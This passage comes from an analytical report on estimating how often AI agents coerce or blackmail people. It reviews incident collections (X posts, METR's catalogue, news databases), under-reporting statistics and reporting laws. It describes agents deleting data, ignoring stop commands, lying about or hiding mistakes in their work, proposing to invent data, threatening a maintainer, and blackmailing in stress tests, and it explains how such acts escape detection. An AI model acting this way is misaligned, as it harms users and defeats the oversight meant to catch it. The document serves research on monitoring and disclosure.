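The check is least informative about false alarms. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behavior they had identified, whereas fewer than one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one in 400 of the other posts, there would be about 450 false reports, about half of the 895. A test on 52 posts could not detect an error rate that low. The researchers instructed the model to choose the lower score when in doubt, which should reduce false reports, but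 the true number of incidents in the posts could still be well below 698.

Some posts may also be fake, since anyone can edit a screenshot. Others may show a real mistake that the user mistook for scheming. Many of the most damaging cases involved deleted files or databases, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have misunderstood their instructions.

#### A rise without a denominator

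The number of distinct incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, and the number that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI is unlikely to explain the whole increase in incidents.

The 4.9-fold rise in reported incidents doesn't show that agents became more inclined to misbehave. OpenClaw and several new models for agent work appeared during those months, so people were probably running many more agents and giving them longer tasks. If the number of agent episodes also grew 4.9-fold, the rate of reported incidents per episode stayed the same. Users may also have become better at documenting what they saw, which would raise the share of posts that score 5 without any change in the agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that they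 can't measure propensity, because they don't know how often models had the chance to scheme and didn't. For the same reason, the firm with the mail agent can't calculate its own risk from the 698 incidents.

The true number of incidents could also be far higher than the number of posts. Users of X include many programmers and AI enthusiasts, and most people who see an agent misbehave presumably never post about it. Employees often can't share a transcript because it contains their company's data, so the posts leave out much of the office work in which an agent would be most likely to find personal secrets.

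#### Looking for threats and blackmail

*Scheming in the wild* reports no cases of blackmail. Its examples mostly involve agents that deleted data, invented results, got around restrictions or lied about their work. Only the matplotlib case involves an agent that threatened or attacked a person to change a decision. The paper describes only some of the 698 incidents, so it could have left out a vague threat, but a clear blackmail attempt would probably have scored highly enough to be included.

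However, the method was not well suited to finding blackmail, because the published list of 175 base terms for scheming includes "coerce", "threatened" and "pressure" but not "blackmail" or "extort". The search could still have found a post about blackmail if the post also used one of the alarm words, such as "terrifying", so it probably missed few cases because of the omission.

The requirement for evidence is a bigger obstacle. The scoring instructions give a zero to any post without a transcript, so a threat that the victim described but did not show would not count. A director whose agent had threatened to reveal his affair would have to publish the threat, and possibly the affair, for the incident to be counted. A programmer whose agent has deleted a database has no such reason to keep quiet, so the collection is much better at detecting deleted databases than blackmail.

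In the incident most like the firm's situation, an OpenClaw agent with access to a user's inbox deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored several commands to stop. So at least one real agent had access to private mail and acted without effective review. The agent did damage but made no threat, and the summary doesn't show whether the inbox held anything it could have used as leverage. If the agent had obeyed the first command, nobody would have reported the incident publicly, even if the inbox had been full of secrets.

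### Why news-based databases miss such events

Researchers also keep general databases of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. These rely heavily on news reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected. Journalists tend to choose stories that are new, emotional or clearly harmful, so they are less likely to report that an agent quietly gave itself extra permissions. Reports can also take weeks or months to reach a database.

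The bias works differently for blackmail. Journalists would be eager to report an AI agent's threat to expose an affair, but they would first have to hear about it from a victim with good reasons to stay silent or an employer with a reputation to protect. Shambaugh's case reached the press because the attack was already public and he had the time and technical knowledge to explain it the same day. A finance director would receive a blackmail threat privately and would not have the same time or knowledge to explain it.

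A case that becomes public can seem better supported than it is. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) reproduces one of Shambaugh's own posts, under an incident title that includes the word "allegedly". The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* also relies on his blog. *Scheming in the wild* adds some investigation, but its view that malicious instructions were not to blame draws on the file the owner supplied. All three accounts trace back to Shambaugh's blog, the agent's public activity or the owner's anonymous statement, so an estimator should not treat them as independent confirmation. Adding up totals from several databases would also count the case more than once.

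News reports can introduce errors. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article about the attack with quotations that Shambaugh never wrote. It later withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them. A database that copied the article before the withdrawal would have included fabricated quotations in its record of a real incident.

### METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses better evidence than most databases, because some of it comes from inside AI companies. METR collected the cases for its Frontier Risk Report, an assessment covering February and March 2026, and continues to add to them. The catalogue lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. They come from three sources:

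- METR's own tests of what models can do supplied 18. It chose the most interesting from a quick review and found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating.
- Public documents supplied 24, of which 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of these happened during real use.
- Companies that took part in the assessment shared two anonymously.

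METR had Claude Opus 4.7 grade each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Twenty-five incidents involved some of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

Neither scale measures harm to a person or pressure on a decision. A blackmail email might score high for overreach but low for deception, because the agent has to reveal itself to make the threat. Judging by its breakdown of sources, METR's catalogue of 44 incidents also omits the best-known candidate for coercion, the matplotlib case, which came from neither company's documents.

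The incident counts reflect what companies disclose as much as how their models behave. Almost half of the incidents come from Anthropic's system cards, and 13 of those concern a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. This could equally mean that Anthropic's models misbehave more or that Anthropic publishes more detail. A company that reported nothing would appear to have had no incidents. METR warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

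METR leaves out tests designed to bring out misbehavior, which keeps the blackmail experiments from inflating the list. Its own 18 cases still don't represent ordinary use, because METR chose the tasks. The same problem arises when a test reaches the live internet, as in the runs where Claude entered three real organizations' systems. People outside the test can suffer the consequences, so such a run is more than a simulation, but it still isn't ordinary deployment, because the researchers set the goal, supplied the tools and chose the number of runs. An estimator can use these runs as evidence of what agents do to real targets, but shouldn't add them to the number of events expected from agents doing office work.

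METR also says that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. That is encouraging for companies that monitor their agents, but it is partly a result of how the incidents were collected. The catalogue includes only incidents that someone noticed, so it would miss any that an agent successfully hid.

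## What an absence of reported cases can and cannot show

When Anthropic published the blackmail tests in June 2025, it said it was not aware of any agentic misalignment in real deployments of its own or other companies' models. That is no longer true of agentic misalignment as a whole, which covers more than blackmail. A year later, Lynch and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, called the matplotlib attack a "real-world warning sign" of agentic misalignment.

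The statement still fits the public evidence if it is limited to blackmail. No published record documents an AI agent threatening, on its own initiative during real work, to reveal someone's secret. The story about the employee's mailbox would be a counterexample if true. *Rogue agents and shadow AI* (Bellan, 2026), published on TechCrunch, presented it as "not a hypothetical" but attributed it only to the investor who told it.

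How reassuring this is depends on two numbers that Anthropic did not give: how many episodes it or anyone else had examined, and how likely it was to hear about a case, especially at companies whose transcripts it cannot read.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent coerces with probability p in each of N independent episodes. The chance of seeing no coercion at all is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks as p grows. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

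**(1 − p)^N = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

**p ≈ 3 / N**

If no events occur in N independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate at about 3/N. If the rate were higher, at least one event would have occurred more than 95% of the time.

In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, ten of the models tested never secretly interfered in 20 runs each. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 15% for any one of those models, and the exact formula gives 13.9%. Pooling all 200 runs would lower the bound to 1.5%, but only if the ten models share a single rate, which is hard to assume when another model secretly interfered in 11 of its 20 runs. Pooling episodes from the same office is also a problem, because they are not independent.

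In those tests, a judge model read every transcript. In an office, a threat may leave no trace that anyone counts. If each coercive act has a detection probability d, an episode produces a *detected* act with probability p × d. The rule applies to that product, so the bound on p becomes:

**p ≤ 3 / (N × d)**

With 10 million episodes and a detection probability d of 50%, zero reports leave open a rate of up to 0.6 coercive acts per million episodes, or six acts in total. Multiplying the formula by N shows that the expected number of acts is at most 3/d, however many episodes there were. That limit rises to 300 acts if people detect 1% of them, and to 3,000 if they detect one in 1,000. A larger N lowers the possible rate per episode, but not the number of people whom agents may have threatened without a report.

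### Why silence cannot separate exposure from propensity

If coercion happens only when the preconditions are present, p is the product of exposure frequency and conditional propensity. The bound then becomes:

**exposure frequency × conditional propensity ≤ 3 / (N × d)**

Zero reports limit the product of exposure rate and propensity, but not either factor separately. Suppose again that agents run 10 million episodes and that people detect half of all coercive acts. If one episode in a million is exposed, there are about 10 exposed episodes. If there are exactly 10, the chance of no detection is (1 − 0.5 × propensity)^10, which falls to 5% at a propensity of about 52%. An agent that coerced in half of all exposed episodes could therefore have produced no reports. The rule of three gives 60% because it allows for fewer than 10 exposed episodes.

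The same absence of reports is far more informative if exposure is common. If one episode in 1,000 is exposed, there are 10,000 chances for coercion, and zero reports rule out any propensity above about 0.06%. The table also includes a detection probability of 1%. "No limit" means that even an agent that always coerced would have more than a 5% chance of producing no reports.

| Exposure frequency | Exposed episodes in 10 million | Highest propensity not excluded if d is 50% | Highest propensity not excluded if d is 1% |
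|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | No limit | No limit |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 52% | No limit |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 5.9% | No limit |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.6% | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 3% |

Stress-test rates help to interpret the second row. With 10 exposed episodes and a 50% chance of detecting each case of blackmail, the chance of detecting no cases would be only about 0.1% if an agent blackmailed as often as Claude Opus 4 did in the test (96%). At GPT-4o's rate of 15%, it would be 46%. Finding no cases would therefore be good evidence against a 96% rate but almost no evidence against a 15% rate.

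A longer period without reports would still not show whether agents rarely meet the preconditions for coercion or rarely coerce when they do. Suppose that in one scenario, one episode in a million meets the preconditions and agents coerce in 20% of those. In another, one in 1,000 meets them and agents coerce in 0.02% of those. Both scenarios produce an expected two coercive acts in 10 million episodes. If half of all acts are detected, the chance of no reports is 35% in the first scenario and 37% in the second, so an absence of reports does little to distinguish them.

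The difference matters once companies change what their agents can read. If wider access to mail raised exposure to one episode in 100 in both worlds, the next 10 million episodes would produce about 20,000 coercive acts in the first world and 20 in the second. To learn which world they are in, researchers would have to measure exposure or propensity directly.

### Silence as evidence for and against

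An upper bound treats every rate below it alike. Bayes' rule instead shows how far silence should move someone who already has an opinion. It multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the chances that each would have produced the silence:

**odds after silence = odds before × P(silence | frequent) / P(silence | rare)**

Suppose "frequent" means 100 expected coercive acts a year and "rare" means one, and an observer initially considers both equally likely. A year then passes without a report.

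| Detection probability | Chance of silence if acts are frequent | Chance of silence if acts are rare | Probability that acts are frequent, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost zero | 61% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 99% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99.9% | 48% |

An absence of reports is evidence against frequent coercion only to the extent that people would have reported such coercion if it had occurred. In the last row, the observer has learned almost nothing from a year without reports.

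In practice, d is also unknown, and the absence of reports is evidence about it too. Suppose an observer thinks d is equally likely to be 50% or 0.1%, regardless of how often agents coerce. After a year with no reports, the observer's probability that coercion is frequent falls from 50% to 36%, and the probability that detection is poor (d = 0.1%) rises from 50% to 76%. Almost all of that 36% comes from the case where detection is poor. Someone who hears of no cases should therefore worry somewhat less about frequent coercion and also trust the reporting system less.

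### From the act to a public report

For someone outside the companies, d covers every step between the threat and a public account of it:

**d = P(noticed) × P(recognized | noticed) × P(attributed | recognized) × P(recorded | attributed) × P(disclosed | recorded)**

*Noticed* means that a person or a monitor sees the act. Users miss some misbehavior even in their own conversations. OpenAI used AI judges to examine conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and found that these were about twice as likely to contain violations of its published rules for model behavior. Some of the failures the judges found seemed imperceptible to users. A threat is harder to overlook, but a mail filter could still move it to a spam folder, which is where the Philadelphia police website put Claude's false tip.

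*Recognized* means that whoever sees the act understands it as coercion. The email to Kyle Johnson in Anthropic's first demonstration referred to "personal considerations" without mentioning the affair, and the model's written reasoning listed plausible deniability as a feature of the draft. A real executive might read it as a veiled threat or as a badly written notice about the software switch.

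*Attributed* means that someone traces the act to an AI agent acting on its own initiative. A director who receives an anonymous message about his affair will probably suspect a colleague or a scammer first. Attribution is especially hard for agents that people run on their own computers. tportal's *Incident koji je sve zabrinuo*, a Croatian account of the matplotlib case, says it is almost impossible to find out who is behind a given OpenClaw agent, because joining the platform takes only an unverified X account and the agent can run locally without central control.

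An act is *recorded* if it enters a log or file where somebody could later count it. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A small firm that uses an agent as an office assistant may keep no record beyond the sent-mail folder, which the agent may have permission to edit.

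*Disclosed* means that someone who knows about the act makes it public. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. They could do this because the agents had written on a public website, whereas a threat sent within a company's mail system would leave no public record for outsiders to find.

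Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first four steps succeed 90%, 70%, 70% and 50% of the time, and that 5% of recorded cases become public. The detection probability is then about 1.1%, and zero reports would be compatible with about 270 coercive acts. If half of all recorded cases became public, that number would fall to 27. The true detection probability is somewhat higher when a developer's monitor can find an act that the victim has kept quiet, because this chain follows only one route.

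#### Who has reasons to stay silent

A victim who reports blackmail, even privately to the IT department or the police, risks exposing the secret. He can instead end the threat by keeping the agent, a small concession compared with what he might lose. Successful blackmail is therefore the least likely kind to become public.

A company that discovers the threat has its own reasons to keep it private. Disclosing it could embarrass an executive, alarm customers whose data the agent also handles, and raise the question of who gave the agent access to the mailbox. The company can switch the agent off and record the event as a software fault.

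A confirmed case could expose a developer to lawsuits and drive away customers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging among other things that the company had discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. According to NPR, the state claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. This allegation is about tests and doesn't concern blackmail. OpenAI responded that it had worked constructively with the state and that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. If the figure is right, the number of incidents a developer has published is a poor guide to the number it knows about.

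Developers also have reasons to disclose incidents. They want other researchers to study the problem, and outsiders may find the incidents anyway. OpenAI has published unflattering findings about itself, though ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes it describing its past disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal." It often waited to combine several cases into one report. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened.

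On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published six cases, including one from May 15 and another from July 18. Staff found the first after ten days and the second on August 9, according to the Romanian news report *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (Mediafax). The public therefore learned of them about four and two months after they happened. Because of such delays, anyone applying the rule of three should leave the latest months out of N or give them a lower d.

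### Is blackmail easier to notice than sabotage?

Blackmail is arguably less likely than sabotage to go unreported, because a threat can change someone's decision only if they read it, whereas sabotage can succeed without anyone noticing. On this view, the absence of reported blackmail is stronger evidence than an absence of reported sabotage would be.

The argument is right about the first step. OpenAI's six cases include misbehavior that a user would hardly ever see, in which agents left themselves instructions to hide mistakes in the summaries they used to continue their work. One agent that had failed to find some historical data proposed making up plausible values and telling the user only if asked. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's monitoring found this type of behavior in 2.15% of the summaries it checked during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. A user without access to those summaries would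 have detected it far less often.

But people may be likely to notice an act and still unlikely to report it. Suppose people notice 90% of blackmail attempts and 10% of sabotage, and that 1% of the noticed blackmail becomes public compared with 20% of the noticed sabotage. The public would then hear of 0.9% of the blackmail and 2% of the sabotage. The argument also applies only to coercion that works through a message to the victim. For example, an agent that writes to the director's wife to create a crisis at home does not need him to know who wrote to her.

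The absence of reported cases is much stronger evidence against the idea that blackmail is already widespread. Some victims would be angry enough, or have little enough to lose, to publish the message. If agents had threatened 1,000 people and each person independently had a 1% chance of going public, the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000. Developers can get stronger evidence than the public can, because they can search transcripts for threatening messages. Threats are written in ordinary language, so they should be easier to find this way than subtle changes to code. A developer that searched office agents' transcripts and found no threats would have better evidence than years without a public report.

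### What drug safety suggests about under-reporting

Nobody has measured d for coercion by AI agents, but researchers have measured something similar for the side effects of medicines. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to a regulator, but most do not. Researchers estimate the shortfall by comparing the reports with a more thorough count, such as a review of hospital records.

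Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir collected 37 studies of this kind from 12 countries in a 2006 review, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. The median implies a detection probability of 6%, so zero reports would be compatible with up to 50 events. That limit would be about 17 events if 82% went unreported and about 150 if 98% did.

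The evidence is mixed on whether people are more likely to report serious cases. In the general-practice studies that found a difference, doctors failed to report 95% of all reactions but 80% of the more serious ones. In several hospital studies, however, 95% of serious reactions still went unreported.

These figures cannot be applied directly to AI agents. Medicine has an established reporting system, trained observers and a list of known side effects to look for, which should make its detection probability higher. A side effect also seldom embarrasses a patient as much as an affair would embarrass a director. On the other hand, a doctor has little reason to report a familiar rash, while the first proven case of blackmail by an office agent would be news around the world. The comparison mainly makes it hard to justify a d close to 100% for a system with no common reporting channel.

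### Estimating missed cases from two sources

Researchers who have two incomplete lists of the same events can estimate how many events both lists missed. The method is called capture–recapture because ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries a mark.

Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 20 coercive acts, a public collection finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The public collection contains five of the developer's 20, so it seems to catch a quarter of all acts. Its 15 cases would then be a quarter of the total, which gives 60. In general:

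**estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both lists**

The two lists together contain 30 different acts, so the estimate implies that another 30 were never found. It assumes that the total number of acts doesn't change between the counts, that researchers can match the same act across lists, and that being on one list doesn't change an act's chance of being on the other.

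For blackmail, the last assumption would probably fail. If agents committed 300 coercive acts, and in 240 of them the victim deleted the message and no developer could see the logs of the computer the agent ran on, neither list could include those 240. Even if the other 60 fit the assumptions perfectly, the formula would return 60, which is a fifth of the true number and the same estimate it would give if the 240 hidden acts had never happened.

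When lists are copied from each other, or from the same blog post, they overlap more and the formula underestimates the total. If the lists cover different agents, such as one with only cloud-based agents and another with mostly agents on people's own computers, they hardly overlap and the formula greatly overestimates the total. A third list lets researchers model some of the dependence between sources, but it can't reveal a group of cases that all three miss.

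The method cannot currently produce an estimate for blackmail, because lists with no confirmed cases give zero divided by zero. It might work for more common misbehavior, such as agents deleting files, but researchers would first have to reclassify the 698 incidents from X and the 44 in METR's catalogue, because the two lists use different definitions and cover different months.

### New models, longer tasks and new roles

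The rule of three assumes that future episodes resemble past ones, but AI agents change quickly. OpenAI's rate for hidden instructions in agents' summaries fell from 2.15% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra, an eightfold difference between two models from the same developer. The rate could also rise with the next model. When a company switches its agents to a new model, the count of episodes without a reported case starts again at zero for that model.

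Exposure can grow faster than task length. Suppose an episode becomes ten times as long, so the agent reads ten times as many messages. Its chances of finding a secret and of reading a shutdown notice each rise about tenfold, as long as both remain small. If the two are independent, the chance that both occur in the same episode rises about a hundredfold. Ten million short episodes without an incident would then provide roughly the same evidence about exposure as 100,000 long ones.

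Past records are even weaker evidence about agents in new roles. OpenAI's tens of millions of monitored coding runs can put a tight upper bound on the rate for coding agents, but almost no bound on the rate for agents that read a director's mail. Totals that combine different roles have the same problem. If only 10,000 of the 10 million episodes without a reported case came from office agents, the bound for office agents at a detection probability of 50% is six in 10,000 episodes, which is 1,000 times looser than the bound for the whole group. Anthropic noted in 2025 that the risk of agents meeting situations like those in its tests grows as companies use agents at larger scale and for more purposes.

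### What reporting duties would bring to light

Legal duties to report incidents could raise d by making disclosure depend less on goodwill, but the duties now in force mostly concern much larger harms than a threat to one executive.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke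 it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An email threatening to reveal an affair would normally meet none of these conditions. Even reported incidents do not automatically become public. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, though it provides for anonymized annual summaries starting in 2027.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, including serious harm to a person's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A lawyer could argue that blackmail based on private mail qualifies. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk already have to report serious incidents to the authorities. For high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, the reporting deadlines are 2 to 15 days, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and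 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026, and an ordinary mail assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires incident reports, takes effect only in January 2027.

Data protection law may cover some cases that AI laws miss. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company generally has 72 hours to notify its regulator of a personal data breach that puts people at risk. If an agent sent the director's private messages to the whole staff, the company might have to report it. The regulator would probably record it as one of thousands of misdirected emails, so a researcher looking for coercion by AI agents could easily miss it. If the agent only threatened to send the messages, the company might conclude that no breach had occurred.

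Under all of these laws, a developer can report only what it discovers. The threat may exist only in a customer's mail system or on a private computer, and the developer's duty to report does not require the victim to tell anyone.

OpenAI's voluntary rules come closer to covering coercion. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models misbehave. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports a target of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed deadline, and blackmail of a customer's employee would probably count as complex. The company keeps discretion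 over what to publish, and its rules do not bind other developers.

OpenAI also warned that its reports describe individual instances and should not be taken as showing how often misalignment occurs. Calculating a rate from them would require the number of episodes the company searched (N), broken down by type of work, and the share of planted threats its search caught, which would give a rough value for d. Neither the framework's published outline nor the laws described here require a company to publish these figures.
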